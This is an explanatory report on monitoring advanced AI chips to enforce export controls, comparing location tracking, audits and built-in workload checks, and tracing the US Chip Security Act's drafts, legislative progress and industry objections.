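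The signature would show which satellite sent the signal, but not where the antenna was. An owner might receive the signal in Singapore and forward it to a chip in Shenzhen. Forwarding it would take at least 8.7 milliseconds, so the device would need a protected clock accurate enough to detect the delay.

Governments could also abandon rules that keep chips out of rival countries. O'Gara and colleagues think regulators might have less need for these rules if they could confidently monitor how the chips are used. But they add that regulators might have to be extremely confident, and that governments would probably still want several layers of defense.

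Location also affects how strong the enclosure has to be. A chip in Texas is much less likely to end up in a Chinese government laboratory than one in Shenzhen. A regulator that sent chips anywhere would have to assume that the best-equipped attackers would get some of them. Barnett wants the next generation of AI chips to work only if they continuously prove their location, which is almost the opposite of what the memo proposes.

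### Recognizing a forbidden workload

A device can stop a forbidden computation only if it can distinguish that computation from a permitted one. Counting FLOP across a cluster is manageable because each chip needs to store only a short entry for every other chip that contributed. Most other rules would require a fuller description of the work, which quickly becomes too large for one device to store.

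Petrie and Aarne estimate that each chip would produce about 10 kilobytes of description a second. A cluster of 100,000 chips would produce a gigabyte a second, and a million chips would produce 10 gigabytes a second, more than a storage drive can record. The devices would therefore have to divide the analysis among themselves and combine the results, and engineers haven't yet worked out how to do this for each kind of rule.

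Developers could not always declare their work in advance either. Some language models use different parts for different pieces of text, and the selection happens during processing. DeepSeek V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, but uses only 37 billion of them at a time. The device would have to check such a model while it was running.

Software that guesses the type of workload from external signs cannot yet replace tracking. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but in tests where nobody was trying to fool them. If such a classifier were wrong about 5 percent of lawful jobs, it would flag 500 out of every 10,000. A regulator could not let a device block all of these automatically, so people would have to review them.

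Splitting a training run makes it even harder to recognize. If every chip has the device and the chips exchange data over approved links, the run's total size can be calculated from their logs. But a cheater might train parts of a model in separate clusters, carry the results out, and load them into the other clusters as ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that delaying outside data by even a few seconds could hinder this kind of parallel training.

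A delay of a few seconds may no longer be enough to hinder training. Ansari describes newer methods that need far less communication. In one example, the chips training INTELLECT-1 synchronized only once every 38 minutes, so a ten-second delay would lengthen each cycle by about 0.4 percent. Petrie and Aarne propose a three-month delay for restarted runs. That would hinder training, but it would also hold up lawful developers with large new datasets unless an auditor approved the data.

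A device could also enforce a computing limit perfectly and still miss a dangerous model. Ansari explains that a developer can train a large model, keep it private, and use it to teach a smaller one that stays below the limit. Adapting an existing model typically takes less than 1 percent of the computing used to train it. Regulators could lower the limit through an update, but that would affect more ordinary users.

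Barnett adds that a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. So once a dangerous model exists, even a small number of chips without the device could be enough to run it.

Tracking is still worse at recognizing workloads, because inspectors and location checks cannot do it at all. Even a simple FLOP counter built into a chip would give regulators information they now get only from customers and data centers. But as long as many powerful chips lacked a counter, it would supplement tracking, not replace it.

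### What three assessments recommend

Three broader assessments compare built-in checks with the tracking methods:

| Method | Scher and Thiergart, 2024 | Ansari, April 2026 | Barnett, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and registering chips | Highly feasible within a year | Needs engineering, but no basic research | Find existing stocks now |
| Physical inspections | Highly feasible within a year | Possible today | Use them alongside checks in the hardware |
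| Timed location checks | Highly feasible in two to four years | Software version needs engineering, but no basic research | Require location checks in the next generation of chips |
| Built-in workload checks | A version added to existing chips could be ready for use in two to three years | Plausible, but needs research and working prototypes | Fund research, since current work must advance beyond prototypes |

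Scher and Thiergart come closest to supporting the memo. They think strong checks built into chips might eventually let governments regulate the chips without locating them. In November 2024 they thought secure versions were at least two years away. Those two years have passed, and the 2026 assessments still describe the technology as in development.

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would take 18 months to four years to develop the mechanisms, which would then take four more years to become widespread. If companies began in January 2027, the mechanisms would be widespread sometime between mid-2032 and early 2035. Ansari also quotes Petrie and colleagues, who develop the flexHEG idea themselves, calling the original vision of fully automatic checking "unlikely to be feasible". One of their reasons is that governments would see it as a violation of their sovereignty.

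Barnett makes the strongest argument for tracking chips first. He classifies losing track of existing chips as difficult to reverse, whereas governments can recover from a failure in hardware monitoring. A government that finds its chips now can add a monitoring device to them later, but if it waits for the device, it may no longer know where many of the chips are.

The three assessments are not fully independent. Barnett and Scher both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Barnett bases his plan on an agreement that Scher helped to design. Barnett also wants governments to be able to halt dangerous AI development, which is a more ambitious aim than export control. Ansari reviewed published research and did not test any devices. But all three favor starting with methods that need no new chips, and the engineering estimates in Petrie and Aarne's own work support that order.

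### Which tracking tasks would remain

The table assumes that engineers can build a device that works as intended and that new AI chips have it.

| Tracking task | Effect of built-in checks | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding chips sold without the device | Leave | Officials must find a chip before anyone can retrofit it |
| Counting chips from makers outside the scheme | Leave | The rules cannot reach a chip that has no device |
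| Checking production at the factory | Leave | Someone must confirm that every new chip has a genuine device |
| Keeping a chip registry | Reduce | Devices need a list of genuine keys, but not owners' addresses |
| Following a chip through each resale | Reduce | A cap on training applies to any owner, but rules about buyers still require records |
| Checking location for a ban in one country | Reduce | A chip might check its own location without reporting it |
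| Visiting data centers to look for missing chips | Reduce | A missing chip still obeys its rules, unless someone has broken the enclosure |
| Checking who owns or rents the chips | Leave | The same calculation looks identical whoever orders it |
| Auditing customers' logs to enforce a cap on training | Remove, if every chip in the run has the device | The devices count the operations themselves |

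## Which methods are governments adopting, and who objects?

The US Congress is close to requiring some kind of check on every advanced AI chip that companies send abroad. The bill, the Chip Security Act, relies on tracking through audits, company records and timed location checks. The first version also required officials to study ways of verifying what chips compute, but a detailed version from June 2026 leaves this out.

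### What the Act would require

Representative Bill Huizenga (2026), the bill's House sponsor, set out the June version in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. It would give the Secretary of Commerce a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that a company exports, reexports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to let someone reliably verify whether the chip has gone illegally to a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or to any other country that Commerce adds.

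The requirement applies to data-center chips in the main export-control classes and to the computers that contain them. It leaves out gaming GPUs and all chips in the United States. Chips already abroad would need a mechanism only if they moved or changed hands again.

The text lists four kinds of mechanism:

- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the buyer's approved location;
- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, made by a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary, or another organization Commerce considers reliable;
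- timed replies to a trusted landmark server, using software or firmware;
- any other mechanism or combination that Commerce decides can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

The "attestations" in the bill are statements made by a company, not generated by a chip with a secret key. They would suit a large US cloud company that runs its own data centers overseas. To rely on them, a US company would have to certify that it kept continuous, secure control of the chips, including during repair and disposal.

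Commerce could choose different mechanisms for different regions and companies. It could also keep a record of every exported chip's location and current user, and require companies to supply the information. This record would resemble the central chip registry that Avellar and Grunewald propose, but Commerce would not have to keep one.

If the president signed the bill on December 31, 2026, the June timetable would set these deadlines:

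| Latest date | What Commerce would have to do |
|---|---|
| July 29, 2027 | Report to Congress on which mechanisms it recommends |
| September 27, 2027 | Publish a proposed rule |
| December 31, 2027 | Issue the final rule and require the mechanisms |
| December 31, 2028 | Report on whether chips need stronger mechanisms |
| December 31, 2030 | Require the stronger mechanisms, if it chooses to |

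Commerce could waive any of the requirements, but only after consulting three other departments and finding that the mechanisms both placed an undue burden on US competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security. It would also have to find that its existing export-control powers had not dealt with competition from foreign chips outside the scheme, and then give Congress a detailed quantitative analysis at least 30 days before the waiver. An administration that disliked the Act might find it easier to write a weak rule than to justify a waiver.

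### How the bill changed

Senator Tom Cotton's *Chip Security Act* (2025), introduced on May 8, was a shorter and stricter bill. It would have required location verification for every covered chip within 180 days, with no list of alternatives and no waiver.

By July 15, 2025, drafters had replaced the 180-day deadline with a one-year deadline (U.S. House of Representatives, *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee kept the longer deadline in the version it approved in March 2026. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the blogger Laiba Rehman compares the committee's version with Cotton's. Rehman has no legal background but quotes the provisions at length.

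| | Cotton's bill, May 2025 | House committee, March 2026 | Huizenga's amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What chips need | Location verification | A mechanism from the list | A mechanism from the list |
| Deadline | 180 days | One year | One year |
| How far Commerce must go | Techniques that are feasible and appropriate | The same, "to the maximum extent practicable" | The same, as far as its own recommendations support |
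| Reporting duty | License holders must report credible information about diversion or tampering | Companies must report when a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip has not been diverted | Commerce may impose the committee's duty |
| Stronger mechanisms | Commerce must require any it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them | Commerce may require them |

The committee's reporting duty was broader than Cotton's in one way. Suppose 50 chips in a Malaysian data center stop answering a landmark server. Under Cotton's bill, the exporter could wait to report this until it had credible information that something was wrong. Under the committee's version, the exporter would have to report the missing replies after a reasonable time for repairs. The June version would let Commerce leave this duty out of its rule.

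Cotton's bill also came closer to built-in enforcement than Huizenga's amendment does. It would have required Commerce to study workload verification and ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, and then to mandate any additional mechanism it found appropriate. Huizenga's amendment names neither method, although Commerce could still study any method it thought might prevent unauthorized use.

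### Complying by inspection alone

The listed mechanisms are alternatives, so if Commerce's rule allowed it, a company could comply through on-site audits alone, without installing location software. Some supporters describe a stronger requirement. FDD Action's *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026) says chip manufacturers would have to implement "technical security measures". Eastland reports that in December, Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted every exported chip "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". Both descriptions fit Cotton's bill better than the later versions.

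Some secure data centers have no outside network connection, so their chips cannot answer a landmark server. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy page supporting the bill, cites audits and company statements as alternatives for these sites.

But the audits only have to be "periodic". Rehman points out that this doesn't require random or short-notice visits, so a company could move evidence before the auditors arrived. Suppose auditors visit a data center in Malaysia every June, and in July the owner sells 400 of its 2,000 H100s to a buyer in Shenzhen. The owner then has eleven months to borrow replacements or prepare replicas. In the Super Micro case, the defendants allegedly set up replicas in time for two scheduled checks.

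The June text also doesn't specify who must carry out an audit or inventory. Commerce could require independent auditors, surprise visits and tests of working chips, or it could accept an annual count by the owner's staff. If it accepted the staff count, it would have to explain how that qualified as "reliable verification".

Commerce is unlikely to do many of the audits itself. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version would create work for ten full-time employees at BIS, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. The estimate covers staff to finish the regulations, process license applications, identify unlicensed exporters and write reports, but no inspectors.

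### The bill's route through Congress

The committee voted on March 26, 2026, a week after prosecutors announced the Super Micro indictment. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) links the bill's new urgency to the indictment. It also describes a voice vote, but Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* reports a 42–0 result, and *Chip Security Act*, on the bill tracker FastDemocracy, lists a recorded vote with the same count. Chairman Brian Mast argued that a country exporting advanced chips must be confident that the Chinese military won't get them, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026).

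Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. Huizenga offered his June amendment to the House version, but the House passed that version without comparable chip provisions, according to Kasanmascheff. In the Senate, negotiators planned to include the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills in a package of amendments, according to *Tech* (2026), a news story posted by Senator Banks's office.

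Pressure grew in November as Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed came under scrutiny. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, promised to work to keep the Senate's chip provisions in the final defense bill. The Trump administration had discussed the three chip bills with lawmakers but not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

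Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed, gave it on December 3. People familiar with the talks told Eastland that the bills had changed only minimally. As of December 4, negotiators had not released the final text, and the Act was not yet law. Both chambers still had to pass the defense bill, as Congress has done every year for half a century. Until the text is public, nobody outside the talks can be sure whether the reporting duty is mandatory or what the waiver allows.

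### Is tracking technically feasible?

Transformer reports that in July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade groups asked the House committee to reconsider the bill's "burdensome" tracking requirements and wanted a full review of technical feasibility first. In March 2026 the association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill again, calling its requirements new, untested and potentially infeasible.

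However, Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately in technical discussions that of course the company could do it. He made the claim in an interview with MIT Technology Review, as retold by Infobae. The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account or respond to requests for comment.

Other evidence supports Foster, whose word alone would not settle much because he wants the bill to pass. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop", and the H100 prototype shows that a chip can answer a timed challenge. Nvidia has also since decided to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States.

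The association's argument about scale is stronger, because a small prototype cannot test it. The trade groups want officials to validate the technology "at a global deployment scale" before requiring it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, because the same groups oppose the deployment that would provide the evidence. Commerce could avoid the problem by starting in a few countries, since the June text lets it vary the mechanisms by region.

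Cost estimates don't settle the dispute either. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, concluded in September that timed checks were the cheapest option, according to Infobae. The Congressional Budget Office expects the bill's mandate on private companies to cost less than $214 million a year, but that mandate covers only requests for information. The office treats the security mechanisms as conditions of an export license and doesn't count their cost to chip companies.

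Nvidia also disputes that there is much smuggling. In October 2026 it told MIT Technology Review that the diversion found by authorities and journalists was insignificant compared with China's existing computing capacity. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's list of alleged cases, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 14 percent of China's estimated capacity at the end of 2025. Without the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases, the total falls to about 30,000, or 1.5 percent. Nvidia's description is therefore reasonable only if most of the allegations in those two cases are wrong.

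Companies on both sides of the argument have money at stake. Nvidia sells more chips if customers face fewer conditions. Companies that sell location software, run landmark servers or audit data centers would gain customers from a mandate, so their claims that the technology is ready also need independent testing. But the amounts are very different. IAPS expects the landmark network to cost at most $12.5 million a year, whereas Nvidia made $2.4 billion in one quarter from licensed chip sales to China.

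### Backdoors and kill switches

In mid-2025 China's cyberspace regulator questioned Nvidia about possible security risks in the H20, a less powerful chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors (hidden ways into a system) or kill switches (ways to disable a device remotely) and explained why it thought both were bad ideas, according to Transformer.

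Supporters of the Act answer that a timed check does not disable the chip, even if the reply shows that the chip has moved, and gives the landmark no information about the chip's workload. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund also quotes Nvidia's own view that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors."

This is a good answer to the claim that location checks would disable chips. It is a less complete answer to the concern about control, because owners required to keep the software running would not control it in the way Nvidia seems to mean. Software that accepts outside messages can also have bugs, though a check that reuses the chip's existing attestation system should add little risk.

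Nothing in the chip security section of the Act's June text directs Commerce to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions. The text gives two examples of such mechanisms, kill switches and geofencing, which stops a device from working outside a set area. The section also does not direct Commerce to require location checks that need hardware changes. Commerce would therefore have no duty to order a kill switch, but that is weaker than a ban, so the Center for AI Safety Action Fund goes too far in claiming that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches.

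The page also claims that the Act does not permit government surveillance, because companies would hold the location data and notify officials only of credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Commerce could set up the system that way, but Huizenga's amendment also lets it verify an exported chip's owner and location and keep a record of both. The record would not reveal what a customer computes, but a foreign government might still object to Washington having a list of its country's largest AI data centers.

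Chinese officials had some basis for their suspicion in 2025. Cotton's bill, then before Congress, ordered a study of ways to change how illegally acquired chips work. That study could have led to a mandatory kill switch, though the bill itself did not require one.

### Could distrust send buyers elsewhere?

A customer can't easily check Nvidia's assurances, because it can't see everything the chip's firmware does. Suppose a bank in Indonesia is choosing between Nvidia and Huawei chips. The bank doesn't plan to smuggle chips and doesn't mind if a server in Jakarta confirms their location. It may still worry that Washington will make Nvidia add another function in a later update, perhaps during a dispute between the United States and Indonesia. A Huawei chip may be slower, but Washington could not order changes to its firmware.

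If enough buyers reasoned this way, US companies would lose sales and the tracking system would cover a smaller share of the world's AI chips. Transformer noted in 2025 that Huawei was still far behind in quality and scale, so most buyers outside China would have lost a lot by switching. Inside China, officials can discourage purchases whether or not American chips have location software, and they already have a reason to favor domestic suppliers.

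Supporters expect tracking to increase exports, since officials who could detect diversion would have less reason to restrict sales to whole regions. Under the June text, Commerce would recommend ways to loosen export controls for chips with security mechanisms, but would not have to loosen any. BIS has just extended its license requirements to Malaysia and four other countries. Buyers there would certainly face a new obligation, but might not get looser controls in return.

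Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, told Transformer in 2025 that location checks make sense only if the US government still cares about limiting China's access to chips, and he was not sure it would for much longer. The administration relaxed its policy on the H200 in January 2026. But it has kept its restrictions on Blackwell chips and added controls on overseas data centers, so location checks would still have rules to enforce.

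### Foster's plan to license chips

A chip keeps working even if a location check finds it in Shenzhen. Foster therefore plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027, according to Infobae. It would require a license to operate an advanced processor, and the processor would have to verify that license before connecting. The plan is the closest any member of Congress has come to proposing the operating licenses that Petrie and CNAS describe, although it would not require checks on what a chip computes.

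The objections to Foster's bill are stronger than those to tracking, because a foreign buyer's computers could be turned off by letting their licenses expire. Supporters of the Chip Security Act can truthfully tell buyers that a location check cannot do this.

Mistakes in licensing would also do more harm than mistakes in location checks. Suppose a hospital group in Malaysia runs 500 H100s on licenses that last 30 days. If a landmark server fails for a week, the chips keep running, though an official may send the hospitals a question. If the licensing office is a week late with the renewals, the chips stop and the hospitals lose 84,000 hours of chip time. A hacker who got into the licensing system might stop chips in many countries at once, or issue valid licenses to smugglers.

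Foreign governments would have more reason to object as well. If a US agency alone signed the licenses, it could use them to pressure a country in a trade dispute, even if every chip there was obeying the rules. The flexHEG proposal would reduce this danger by requiring several governments to sign any change in the rules. Sharing control would be a much larger concession for the United States than collecting location data.

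Foster's plan addresses a weakness in the Chip Security Act, because it would let officials stop chips that no inspector could reach. He could make it less disruptive by allowing longer licenses, but that would also give smugglers more time to use the chips. With a one-year license, a server that reached Shenzhen the day after its renewal could run for almost a year before it stopped.
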